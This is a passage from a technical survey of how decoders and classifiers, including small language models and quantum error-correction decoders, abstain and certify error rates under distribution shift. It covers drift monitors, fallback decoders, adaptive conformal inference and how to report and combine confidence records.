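When the share was 10%, no run produced a certificate, even with fresh labels. This is expected, because if a tenth of the right answers become wrong at every high confidence level, no threshold can give more than 90% precision.

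Small conditional shifts are hard to detect even when some of the traffic is labelled. A monitor that labelled 5% of it detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. A shift of that size can use up a quarter of the permitted 10% error rate.

### Prediction sets that stay small

One might hope that prediction sets would grow when a decoder meets unfamiliar inputs and so warn the user. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this on seven datasets by adding random noise to every feature of the test inputs. They compared ordinary conformal sets, based on the tree's probabilities, with sets that also use a measure of ignorance. This measure rises when an input fits the tree's rules poorly. Both methods used the same tree and calibration data:

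| | Set coverage without noise | Set coverage with noise | Average set size with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal sets | About 90% | 55.0% | 1.09 |
| Sets that use ignorance | About 90% | 77.3% | 4.10 |

The noise, which had the same standard deviation as the feature, lowered the tree's accuracy to 50.2%. The ordinary sets hardly grew, presumably because the tree still gave most of the probability to a single answer. Their size would therefore have given a user little sign that nearly half of them now omitted the right answer. The other sets grew from 1.35 answers to 4.10, a clear warning, but they still missed the 90% target.

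Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez call this covariate shift, but noise also changes how likely each answer is for a given input, as when the flip rate rises in the three-copy code. Knowing how common each noisy input had become would therefore not be enough to restore the guarantee.

In a milder test on ten datasets, they hid one feature from the tree, trained it on the lower half of that feature's range, and tested it on the upper half. Coverage was 66.7% for the ordinary sets and 69.7% for the sets that used the measure of ignorance. The measure probably helped less here because the tree had no access to the feature that had shifted.

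### Intervals outside the range of the training data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods that predict a number and give an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They used seven engineering datasets. In the mild shift, new inputs overlapped with old ones but came mostly from one end of the range. In the severe shift, they fell outside the old range or came from a new operating regime. Five of the methods show the pattern:

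| Method | Set coverage, no shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Interval width under severe shift, as a share of the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Random forest quantiles | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

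Under severe shift, the share of intervals containing the true value fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The Gaussian process did best on average, but its intervals spanned two thirds of the target's range. The twelfth method reweights its calibration data and can abstain. It withheld 85% of answers under severe shift, which is reasonable when the old data contain nothing like the new inputs. On one dataset it still gave intervals for 3% of the inputs, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

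The heating-load dataset shows why conformal calibration didn't help. The models learned from buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25% and predicted the load for buildings at 40%. A tree gives any input beyond its last split the same prediction as the nearest training examples, so two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², while the true average was 25.4. Calibration had widened the intervals only enough to cover the errors on buildings with ratios up to 25%. Across the tree-based methods, the intervals contained the true load for 2% to 4% of the new buildings.

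Conditional shift was less damaging in this benchmark. Average set coverage was 81% on the two datasets where the relationship between input and answer changed, and 46% on the five where the inputs left the old range. The impossibility argument shows that checking unlabelled inputs can't rule out a severe failure, but not that such a failure is likely.

The conditional shifts were still serious, and one of them was hard to detect from the inputs. An air-quality sensor was calibrated before December and used through the winter. On any single feature, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the old range. But from December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value only 69% to 74% of the time.

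A badly chosen calibration set can have the same effect as drift. Using turbofan engine data, Lawal and colleagues compared calibration on whole engines kept out of training with calibration on random readings, some from engines the model had already seen. Readings from familiar engines are easier to predict, so calibrating on random readings made the intervals too narrow. On new engines, split conformal coverage was 96% with whole engines and 90% with random readings. Repeated measurements from the same device, patient or session should therefore all be in the calibration set or all be outside it.

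### Confidence that outlasts its evidence

Confidence can still help rank predictions by their likely error when it is no longer reliable as a probability. In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 60% of the true values under severe shift, but wider intervals still tended to go with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Withholding the predictions with the widest intervals would therefore probably have removed many of the worst ones.

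Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) say in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most selective classification methods were designed for data without shift. They propose two margin-based scores that rank shifted inputs more reliably. A better ranking lowers the selective risk at a given coverage but doesn't set an upper limit on that risk.

Drift can also remove evidence from the input. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first showing it up to 18 frames of each video and then only 6. Its average stated confidence barely fell, from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run, the average probability of its top answer rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

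Confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. When the model lost two thirds of the frames, its error rate at full coverage rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the small drop in its confidence doesn't support Ortiz's conclusion that it can't detect when it lacks evidence. Abstaining below a fixed threshold on stated confidence worked about as well as before, with selective risk staying near 9% while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

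Another of Ortiz's tests is stronger evidence of a problem. It used frames from only one half of each video, which can remove the event that a question is about:

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average probability of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, from the whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, from the whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, from the first half | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, from the second half | 78.7% | 0.872 |

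When the model was given frames from only the first half, its accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points but its average probability fell by only 1.0, so its overconfidence grew from 4.7 points to 8.8. The test's 300 questions are too few to measure these differences precisely, but overconfidence grew in all three conditions with fewer frames.

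## Noticing drift and restoring a guarantee

A system can react to drift only if the drift can be seen in the inputs, the outputs or later feedback. The input-fit field of the runtime record is meant to detect drift in the inputs. It helps with abstention only if the decoder makes more mistakes on unusual inputs, which varies by application.

### The cost of the better explanation

Suppose a sender transmits packets of ten bits, each bit as three copies. Nine packets in ten meet a flip rate of 0.1, but one in ten meets a burst of noise that raises the rate to 0.3. The decoder always assumes 0.1. It therefore gives every split vote a gap of 2.20 and a confidence of 0.90, whatever happened to the rest of the packet. But a burst makes split votes more common (63% of bits instead of 27%), so the other nine bits are evidence about the noise:

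| Split votes in the packet | Gap for each split vote | Cost of the best explanation of the packet | Chance of a burst | Correct confidence for a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 4.4 | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 11.0 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 8 | 2.20 | 17.6 | 96% | 0.71 |

The gap compares two explanations of the input, and the weight of the better one shows whether either is plausible under the decoder's noise model. A matching decoder already computes this weight when it works out the gap. Hoyt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Model Compatibility Provides Information beyond the Logical Gap*, use the gap and this weight to decide which quantum results to withhold.

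With an exact decoder and a correct noise model, the gap alone determines the probability of error, and the cost adds no information. When the model is wrong, the cost helps only if the real noise makes one explanation more likely, relative to the other, than the model assumes. A change that raises the probability of both explanations by the same factor produces unusual inputs but leaves the odds between them unchanged.

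Hoyt and colleagues convert both numbers to percentiles and withhold the outputs with the highest values of

1 − (percentile of the gap) + α × (percentile of the cost).

With α = 0.05, an output at the 20th percentile for gap and the 99th for cost scores 0.85, and one at the 17th percentile for gap and the 10th for cost scores 0.835. The decoder therefore withholds the first output sooner, even though its gap is larger.

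Tests of this ran on two IBM processors between July and September 2026, using repetition codes, the quantum version of the three-copy code. The noise drifted so much that in one recording the share of checks that fired ranged from 9% to 35%. A noise model built from IBM's calibration data predicted that 1% of runs would exceed a certain cost, but about 26% of the real runs did.

The table compares the combined score with the gap alone when both withhold the same share of outputs:

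| Experiment | Share withheld | Cut in remaining errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, distance 7 | 15% | 10.6% | 8.4% to 16.2% |
| IBM, distance 9 | 15% | 28.8% | 26.8% to 30.2% |
| Google surface code, distance 5, ten rounds | 90% | 75.4% | 50.8% to 100% |
| Google magic states, three-cycle version | 30% | 34.7% | 27.2% to 42.4% |

The IBM result at distance 9 is the most useful for a system that has to answer most of the time. The Google surface-code figure is larger, but it applies only after nine runs in ten are discarded, and its wide interval suggests that few errors remained. Magic states are resources that a quantum computer prepares in advance and can prepare again after a rejection. For these, "errors" means the measured shortfall in fidelity. When fidelity was instead held at 97%, the combined score accepted 30% more states.

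Choosing α takes labelled runs. Hoyt and colleagues had them because they knew which value they had stored, but in the middle of a real computation that value is unknown. The combined score also needs a threshold certified on fresh examples, as any score does.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network has no fault weights for computing such a cost, so designers usually measure how far an input lies from the training data. Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* for a classifier that predicts a gene mutation in leukaemia patients from measurements of their bone marrow cells. They summarised each patient's cells as a probability distribution, measured its divergence from the training distribution, and withheld the prediction if the divergence was too large. They set the threshold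 using labelled data from a fifth of the new patients.

The classifier learned from patients treated in 2019 and 2020. One test group came from the same laboratory and protocol but from 2013 to 2018, and the other from a protocol with different reagents:

| Test group | Error rate before abstention | Right predictions kept | Wrong predictions kept | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
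| Different reagents | 21% | About 60% | About 20% | About 8% |
| Different years | 16% | Over 95% | Over 95% | About 16% |

The monitor worked well when the reagents changed, but it rejected almost no patients from the earlier years. As a result, the patients whose samples looked ordinary had about twice the error rate after abstention of those from the visibly different group (last column). The earlier samples closely resembled the training data, and the classifier may have made most of these errors even without drift, so the monitor didn't necessarily fail to detect drift. But a user who took "close to the training data" to mean "probably right" would have placed more trust in the group with the higher error rate.

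A score can also take the prediction into account. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) use a diffusion model to estimate how likely the input and the model's prediction are together. They report that this estimate correlates strongly with prediction error on tasks that include fluid simulations, satellite images and brain tumour scans. Such a score could flag an implausible prediction for an ordinary input, which a distance based on the input alone would miss.

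### Alarms on a stream of inputs

It takes a long run of split votes, not just one, to indicate drift. If the flip rate in the three-copy code rises from 10% to 12%, the majority's error rate rises from 2.8% to 4.0%, and the share of split votes rises from 27% to 32%. A test on that share, with a 5% false-alarm rate, needs about 575 inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Checking answers against labels would take about 1,400 inputs for the same chance. Unlabelled monitoring can therefore be both faster and cheaper, provided the drift changes the quantity being monitored.

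Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, compared several such monitors on small language models that choose from a list of options. Each simulated stream had 200 ordinary questions followed by 200 shifted ones. Two of the monitors below use CUSUM, which adds up how far a signal exceeds its normal level and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The third compares the frequencies of the model's last 50 answers with their usual frequencies. These are the shares of streams in which each monitor noticed the change, for the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B:

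| What it monitors | New subject area | New classes | Changed class frequencies | Changed option list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | 97% | 98% | 0% | 1% |
| Learned risk score | 99% | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Frequencies of the answers | 97% | 94% | 95% | 70% |

When the class frequencies change, each question still looks ordinary and the model's confidence stays the same, so only the third monitor detects the change. It took about 37 questions to do so. It also raised false alarms in 6% of unshifted streams for this model and 10% for a larger one, against a target of 5%.

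An alarm doesn't mean accuracy has fallen. In the tests with changed class frequencies, the fine-tuned model got about 90% of questions right, compared with 79% on its ordinary mix of tasks, because the news-sorting task in those tests was easier. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the decoder is working either, since all three monitors would miss the inverting fault in the three-copy code if both bits were equally common.

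### Certified thresholds for known conditions

SHIFT-JEV also selects individual answers to withhold, scoring each with a logistic regression that predicts whether it is wrong. The regression's inputs include the entropy, the top probability, the margin, the number of options and the probability the model gives to valid option labels. For the smaller model, they also include whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

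Saeed and colleagues fit this score on half of their calibration data and use the other half to certify a threshold by fixed-order testing. Each known set of conditions, or regime, has its own threshold. The system assigns each input to the regime whose examples are nearest. If the input is too far from every regime, or if a stream monitor has raised an alarm, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two practice shifts.

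They tested the system on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, and counted how often the selective risk exceeded the 10% target. The 27 tests for each model reuse the same questions, so they aren't independent:

| Rule | Tests above 10%, smaller model | Coverage | Tests above 10%, larger model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
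| Conformal sets with a single option | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Learned score from uncertainty signals, one certified threshold | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full system with regimes | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
| Full score, stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

The conformal sets did badly partly because they bound how often the set omits the right option, which is a different quantity, and partly because they answered more questions. Comparing the learned score with the top probability is fairer because both rules use the same certification procedure. On the larger model the two rules also had almost the same coverage, but the rule using the learned score exceeded the target in three tests, while the one using the top probability exceeded it in five.

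Choosing a threshold by regime added little. The simplest rule, which applies the stricter threshold to every input, exceeded the target least often. Saeed and colleagues found this rule while analysing these results, so it needs testing on new data. None of these rules has a guarantee on the shifted datasets.

Saeed and colleagues deliberately left distance from the training data out of the risk score. An earlier version included it and learned from the two practice shifts that the model tends to be wrong on distant inputs. This was true for customer requests with dozens of possible intents, but not for an easy dataset with new classes. Distance was also misleading for general-knowledge questions, which were close to the training data but which the model often got wrong with high confidence. By itself, distance ranked errors at about chance level, with an AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model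 and 0.50 for the larger one. Including it raised the number of tests above target, summed over three target levels, from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one.

This seems to conflict with the quantum results, where unusual inputs were riskier. The likely explanation is that matching cost is directly related to error, since a high cost usually means more faults, which make decoding harder. Hoyt and colleagues also fitted their weight α on the device they tested. Distance in a language model's internal features, however, can reflect a new topic, an easier task or just a different writing style. Designers should therefore check that input fit predicts errors on labelled examples, preferably from several kinds of shift, before adding it to a confidence score.

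Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm also had mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, the share of streams with a selective risk above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the dataset with new classes, that share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, even though coverage fell from 14% to 5%.

### Rolling back to another decoder

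A system can fall back on a conventional decoder's answer instead of withholding one. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (Elnashar, 2026) simulates this for a neural radio receiver. The neural and conventional receivers process every time slot in parallel, and the system switches to the conventional output if they disagree on more than 5% of bits.

The neural receiver had trained on signals with one or two groups of pilot symbols, the known symbols that help a receiver estimate the channel. The mobile standard also allows a third group. With three, the neural receiver decoded every block wrongly at signal-to-noise ratios of 4 dB and above, although the format and size of its outputs looked normal. The conventional receiver had no difficulty. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio at which each system reached a block error rate of 10%:

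| Condition | Conventional | Neural | Switch on disagreement | Switch by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of pilots | 6.4 dB | Fails | 6.4 dB | Partly fails |
| Very fast movement | Fails | 12.4 dB | Fails | 12.4 dB |

Switching to the conventional receiver when the two receivers disagree fixes the first problem but causes the second. When the phone moves very fast, the conventional receiver fails, and the system discards good neural outputs because they disagree with bad conventional ones. Even at the highest signal strength tested, this happened in 18% of slots and kept the block error rate above 10%. The alternative rule uses the receiver with the higher relative confidence on the disputed bits. It handles fast movement well, but with three groups of pilots the neural receiver often assigns high confidence to wrong bits. No single disagreement threshold worked for both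 fast movement and three pilot groups.

A rollback is therefore only as safe as the fallback decoder is under the same drift. The system also misses milder failures. With a simpler modulation, the neural receiver needed about 2 dB more signal than the conventional one, but the two disagreed so little that the system rolled back in only 2% of slots.

Elnashar reports an added delay below 5%, but for the whole system this holds only on the processor where the neural network ran slowly. On the graphics card, total time per slot rose 41%, from 32.6 to 46.0 milliseconds, mostly because the conventional receiver also has to run. The comparison step takes less than a millisecond.

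### Weighting old examples

If only the mix of inputs has changed, old labelled examples can still certify the decoder. The designer gives each old example x the weight

w(x) = (how often x occurs now) / (how often it occurred before).

Suppose the channel in the three-copy code stays the same, but a filter before the decoder removes enough unanimous strings that half of the remaining inputs are split votes. Each old split vote gets a weight of 0.50/0.27 = 1.85, and each old unanimous string gets a weight of 0.50/0.73 = 0.68. Among 1,000 old examples, the majority rule typically makes 27 errors on split votes and one on a unanimous string. The weighted count is 27 × 1.85 + 0.68 = 50.7, which gives the correct error rate of 5.1% on the new mix.

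If nothing had been filtered and the flip rate had instead risen to 21%, half of the votes would also be split, so the unlabelled inputs would look the same. The weights and the estimate would be unchanged, but the true error rate would be 11.5%. Weighting assumes covariate shift, which the unlabelled inputs can't confirm.

It also assumes that every kind of new input appeared in the old data, since no weight can make up for a missing example. Large weights also make the result depend on a few old examples. In the filtered case, the 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 790 unweighted ones for estimating an average over all the new inputs.

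### Fresh labels

Labelling new examples avoids both assumptions, because the designer can repeat the binomial test on current data. The new certificate assumes instead that the next inputs will resemble the ones just labelled. Certifying a selective risk of 1% takes at least 299 checked answers, so a system that can check 100 a day needs three days. The certificate then describes average conditions over those three days, and may already be out of date if the channel changes within hours.

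Retraining the decoder on the new labels also invalidates every old threshold. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on each new dataset in turn and certified a new threshold for each regime on 160 further examples. On the dataset with new classes, the smaller model went from answering nothing to answering 44.5% of questions, with 4.5% of those answers wrong. On the original tasks, however, the selective risk was 11.6%, above the 10% target.

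On a set of financial news items, the system answered only 1.2% and got 40% of those wrong. A threshold that strict would have accepted about two of the 160 calibration examples, far too few to certify it. The system had probably assigned the inputs it answered to the wrong regime, so they passed a threshold certified for easier questions. A certificate for a regime is therefore useful only if the system can recognise which inputs belong to that regime.

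A system should also check that an update helps before deploying it. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on 80 held-out examples and lowers accuracy on older data by at most five percentage points. This test correctly rejected every update trained on data with no shift. But it also rejected updates that improved the larger model by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 examples were too few to confirm the gains.

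### Adaptive conformal inference

When the right answer becomes known soon after each output, a system can adjust continuously. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. At each step t, the system builds a conformal set with permitted error α_t. It then learns the right answer, sets err_t to 1 if the set omitted it and to 0 otherwise, and updates

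α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the long-run target and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, because it follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the number of misses differs from αT by exactly (α_1 − α_(T+1))/γ. The value of α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the set contains every answer, so the next step must be a hit, and above 1 it is empty, so the next step must be a miss. If α_1 starts at 10%, the observed miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most

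(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.01, this falls to one percentage point after 9,100 steps. With γ = 0.05, it takes 1,900 steps, but the sets change size more abruptly.

This guarantee covers a long-run average, so it provides very little information about the current input. A system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would meet a 10% target exactly. The guarantee can also hold when misses cluster during a severe failure, as long as enough hits surround the cluster. If a decoder answers only when the set contains one option, the rule limits its long-run undetected error rate, but not its selective risk. The system also needs the correct answer for each output it withholds, because updating only on the answers it gave would break the guarantee for the full stream.

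### Promising low error and a minimum coverage

A decoder can keep its error rate low by rarely answering, so an operator may want guarantees on both its error rate and how often it answers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study when a designer can use old labelled examples and new unlabelled ones to certify that, on new inputs, selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) is at most α and coverage (the fraction of inputs answered) is at least β. Their procedure issues no certificate unless the evidence supports both bounds.

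In the three-copy code with a flip rate of 0.1, suppose the selective risk must not exceed 1%. Answering only unanimous inputs gives a coverage of 73% and a risk of 0.14%. Majority voting is wrong on 10% of split votes, so the decoder can also answer about a quarter of them, chosen at random, before the overall risk reaches 1%. This raises coverage to 80%, the highest any rule can achieve at this risk.

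The number of examples needed depends on the slack s, the distance between the promised coverage and this maximum. It also depends on κ, how far the error rate of the last inputs accepted exceeds the limit, which is 10% − 1% = 9 percentage points here. Apart from constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues' procedure needs

- labelled old examples in proportion to β/(κs)², to certify the risk
- unlabelled new examples in proportion to β/s², to certify the coverage.

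Promising 79% instead of 75% cuts the slack from five points to one, which makes both numbers about 26 times as large. No amount of labeled data can support a promise of 81%, so the operator then has to improve the decoder or relax one of the promises.

These rates hold under covariate shift when the designer knows the weights w(x) exactly. If the designer knows only an upper limit on the weights, Liu and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can reliably certify every achievable pair of promises, however much data it has. Their practical version therefore assumes that the inputs fall into a fixed number of groups, each with one weight.

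Estimating even these few weights takes a lot of data. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure with known weights issued certificates in 583 and the practical version in only 8, and neither issued a false certificate. In one setting the practical version needed about a million examples to certify reliably, 64 times as many as the known-weights version. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which provides neither guarantee, indicated success in 40 settings, and Liu and colleagues found significant violations in all of them.

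They also tested the practical version on a question-answering system calibrated on Wikipedia questions and used on news articles, with a target of at most 10% wrong answers at 60% coverage. The procedure did not certify the target in any of the 2,000 runs, half with each of two language models. Labels examined afterwards showed that this was correct, because at a 10% error rate the models could answer only about 5% and 21% of the questions. But the procedure certifies so rarely that it would probably have given the same result for an achievable target, so this is weak evidence that it can tell achievable targets from impossible ones. A simpler method that did not allow for error in its estimates certified the target in 99.9% of the runs with the weaker model, whose answers were then wrong 28% of the time.

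### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Weighting doesn't help with inputs unlike anything in the old data, but abstention can still give a guarantee for them if the right answer follows a fixed rule of limited complexity. Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser developed this idea in 2020. Their learner takes labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another, which may be completely different. It limits both wrong answers on the new inputs and abstentions on inputs like the old ones.

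The method considers every rule that agrees with the labelled examples and abstains where those rules could disagree too much. For example, suppose the right answer is 1 when a measurement exceeds some unknown threshold and 0 otherwise, and in the training data, 2 is labelled 0 and 5 is labelled 1. The threshold could be anywhere between 2 and 5. For a new measurement of 10, every possible threshold gives 1, so the learner can answer. At 3.5 the possible thresholds disagree, so it should abstain. A criterion based on distance from the training data would tend to do the reverse, because 10 is farther from the labelled examples than 3.5 is.

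Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improved the guarantee by giving each abstention a cost c, as in Chow's rule. Their algorithm chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst possible loss over all rules consistent with the training data. With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, the expected loss is at most

c × D + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where D is the statistical distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap, and d measures the complexity of the class of rules (its VC dimension). With c = 0.1, D = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. A similar guarantee holds if an attacker who knows the algorithm replaces some of the test inputs, with D replaced by the share of inputs changed.

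The bound requires each input to have only one right answer. This rules out most channel decoding, because a received word such as 111 can come from either message. The bound would suit a network that imitates a deterministic conventional decoder, but only if the class of rules is fairly simple. If d is one million, for example, the second term stays above 1 until n reaches about 55 million. The efficient version also relies on a routine that finds the best-fitting rule, and finding that rule is NP-hard even for some simple classes.

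An alternative that takes less computation is to test the new distribution as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced this approach in 2023. Their learner either returns a classifier with a guaranteed error rate on the new distribution or rejects that distribution entirely, and it must usually accept if nothing has changed. Efficient algorithms exist for some simple classes of classifier, such as those that split the inputs with a plane, when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution. But a small group of strange inputs can make the learner reject all the others too.

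In many applications, each decision also affects the next input. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the 2020 model to a system that learns a sequence of actions from an expert and then works in a changed environment. It has the expert's actions from the old environment, but only the situations the expert passed through in the new one. The system follows one policy that fits the training data and stops as soon as any of a selected group of other policies that fit equally well would act differently.

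For deterministic policies, this limits both how often the system stops in the old environment and how much worse than the expert it does before stopping in the new one. The number of training sequences needed doesn't grow with their length, unless length affects the total cost or the number of possible policies. But the constants in the stated bound are so large that keeping both quantities below 10% with 95% confidence requires about a million sequences from each environment under that bound, even with only 1,000 possible policies.

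In 2023, Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke and colleagues studied a different kind of sequence, which mixes ordinary random inputs with ones that an adversary has inserted. In their model, the adversary chooses the inserted inputs but not their correct answers, which follow the same rule as all the others. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for abstaining on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on an inserted one. According to Liu and colleagues, Edelman and Goel (2026) have since proved tight bounds on abstention under such insertions.

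## Writing the record, passing it on and guarding it against misuse

A runtime record is easiest to misuse after its issuer passes it on. Another program may combine it with other records or keep only some of the outputs, and an auditor may have to judge whether the issuer was honest. A record that will be passed on therefore needs more detail in the six fields introduced at the start: exactly what each number measures, which decoder and calibration set produced it, and when it stops being valid.

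### One record, filled in

In one version of the three-copy code, the sender transmits +1 or −1 three times. In this example, both bits are equally common, the channel adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the values 0.9, 1.1 and −0.2 arrive. The decoder adds them, gets 1.8 and returns 1. The log-odds are twice the sum, so the confidence is σ(3.6) = 0.973. The decoder answers when its confidence is at least 0.95. On 1,000 fresh labelled inputs, it would typically answer 816 and get 5 of those wrong.

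| Field | Value for this output | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Answer: 1 | This input |
| Reason | Confidence is above the threshold of 0.95 | This input |
| Confidence | 0.973 | All inputs with the same score |
| Stability radius | 1.04 for the answer, 0.19 for the decision to answer; Euclidean length; failure probability 0 | This input |
| Agreement | No: a decoder that reads only the last copy returns 0, with confidence 0.60 | This input |
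| Input fit | 61% of inputs have values that are more spread out | This input beside the calibration inputs |
| Certified bound | Selective risk at most 1.3%, with 95% confidence (5 errors in 816 answers) | The average answered input |
| Identifiers | Versions of the decoder, score, threshold and comparison decoder; the calibration set | The whole system |
| Scope | Independent noise with standard deviation 1; equally common bits | The whole system |
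| Dates | Issued 1 December 2026; expires 8 December, or at the first drift alarm | The whole system |

This output has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, about twice the certified limit for the average answer, because its confidence is not far above the threshold.

The radius has two values because a change of length 0.2 can make the decoder abstain but cannot make it return 0. Both values are exact, so their failure probability is 0. The disagreement is less serious than it looks because the other decoder is barely better than guessing here and the confidence of 0.973 already accounts for the last copy.

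When the decoder abstains, the reason affects what the consumer should do next. A retransmission may fix low confidence caused by random noise, but probably won't help if the input is unusual because of a broken sensor. If the certificate has expired, the input may be ordinary.

A certificate's scope matters because the certificate can fail while the decoder still looks usable. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested language models on a different collection of network traffic from the one used to calibrate them. Accuracy was as high as 78% in some cases, but the conformal sets missed the right answer every time because nearly all of them were empty.

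### Adding up errors over several steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and each errs on at most 1% of runs. Then at most 10% of runs contain an error. If each step errs on exactly 1% of runs, the share is 10% when no two errors fall on the same run, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% when the steps err independently, and 1% when all ten steps err on the same runs.

Li proves that the lower figure holds if each step errs on at most 1% of the runs in which every earlier step was right, even if the steps aren't fully independent. An ordinary certificate doesn't guarantee that condition. If errors never coincide, for example, the tenth step errs on 1% of all runs but on 1.1% of the 91% still free of errors.

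Measuring how often steps fail together can tighten the sum, but the gain may be small. In a two-step system that detected network attacks and then identified them, auditing both steps together tightened the limit by 13.7%. When Li had only separate certificates and a bound on the overlap, the average gain was 0.6%. With three or more steps, even knowing exactly how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine the total.

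*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that the sum, which works for probabilities of failure, does not work for the sizes of errors. If two steps measure lengths of 100 and 99, each to within 1%, and a third step subtracts them, the difference should be 1 but could come out anywhere from −0.99 to 2.99.

The error rates must also have the same denominator. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that try a cheap language model first and pass the query on when its confidence is low. The stages' undetected error rates can be added because they are all fractions of the total number of queries. Selective risks can't, since each is a fraction of the queries that one stage accepts. A stage that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong has a selective risk of 20% but adds 2% to the system's error rate. The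 paper's method fixes several candidate sets of thresholds, selects one using separate data, and certifies each stage on further data.

Two details limit what a consumer can conclude from the guarantee. The main comparison allows accepted wrong answers on up to 45% of all queries, which is very loose. When every stage rejects a query, the system still returns its most confident answer, but the certificate doesn't count that answer as an error even if it is wrong. A consumer who receives every answer needs a bound that includes those errors.

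### Selecting again

A consumer may filter the decoder's answers further, for example by keeping only those with an unusual input fit. This can't raise the undetected error rate, because it adds no wrong answers, but it can raise the selective risk. If the consumer keeps 90 of the 816 answers and all 5 errors are among them, the selective risk rises from 0.6% to 5.6%.

The same can happen when the consumer keeps only one kind of answer, such as the decoded 1s when most of the sent bits are 0.

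Choosing the most confident of many outputs can be worse still. Suppose a decoder gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and a fault gives the wrong ones the highest confidence. If a consumer picks the most confident output from each batch of 100, the pick is wrong whenever the batch contains an error, which happens 63% of the time. Real decoders are rarely this bad, but Dentelski's distance-9 network also had more failures among its most confident outputs than its calibration curve predicted.

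Conformal sets have the same weakness. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far below the target on cases that someone has selected as interesting. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims for coverage given that a case was selected, by calibrating on examples that remain comparable to the new case after selection.

If the filter is simple and fixed in advance, the designer can apply both rules to fresh labelled examples and run the binomial test on those that pass. If 90 pass and one is wrong, the limit on selective risk is 5.2%. This is higher than the original 1.3% mainly because fewer examples remain.

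A consumer who picks the smallest of several valid prediction sets for the same input can lose the coverage guarantee. Suppose two methods each miss the right answer on 10% of inputs, never on the same ones, and return an empty set whenever they miss. Picking the smaller set then misses 20% of the time. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) preserves the guarantee by limiting how strongly the choice can depend on the data and requiring each method to miss less often. To miss at most a fraction α after selection, each method may miss at most (α − τ)e^(−η), where η and τ measure that dependence. With α = 10%, η = 0.5 and τ = 1%, this limit is 5.5%.

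### Stopping a quantum computation early

In a long quantum computation, the decoder processes the measurements in batches called windows and gives each window a confidence score, so a controller can stop a run as soon as one window's score is too low. *Error mitigation for logical circuits using decoder confidence* examines when stopping early is worthwhile.

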